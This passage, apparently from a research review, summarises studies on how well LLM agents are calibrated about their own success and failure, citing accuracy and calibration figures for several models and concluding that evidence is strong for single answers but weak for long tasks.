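Good calibration on questions doesn't guarantee good judgement in longer work. According to *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 answered 83.8% of one set of questions correctly, and its average stated confidence was also 83.8%. The same model found only 35% of the gaps in Trinh and colleagues' software tasks.

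The evidence from agents is mixed. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than a 32-billion-parameter model but had about twice the calibration error (0.248 versus 0.125). In the household tasks, models that completed more of them also tended to judge their progress better, but these weren't always the models their developers market as the most capable. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, did better than the larger Sonnet 5.5 on both counts. Reasoning may help with some judgements and not others. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) found that reasoning models were better at deciding whether they needed a tool, but Barkan and colleagues found no benefit for predicting success on software repairs.

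The evidence that more capable agents are better at judging how likely they are to fail is therefore fairly good for single answers and weak for long plans. The two large studies of coding agents tested no model released after 2025, and their tasks were far shorter than the week of work that GPT-6 Astra can now complete. Results from Hathidara and from Trinh and colleagues suggest that targeted training may improve this judgment more than general capability does, but both sets of results come from small or medium-sized models trained on short tasks.
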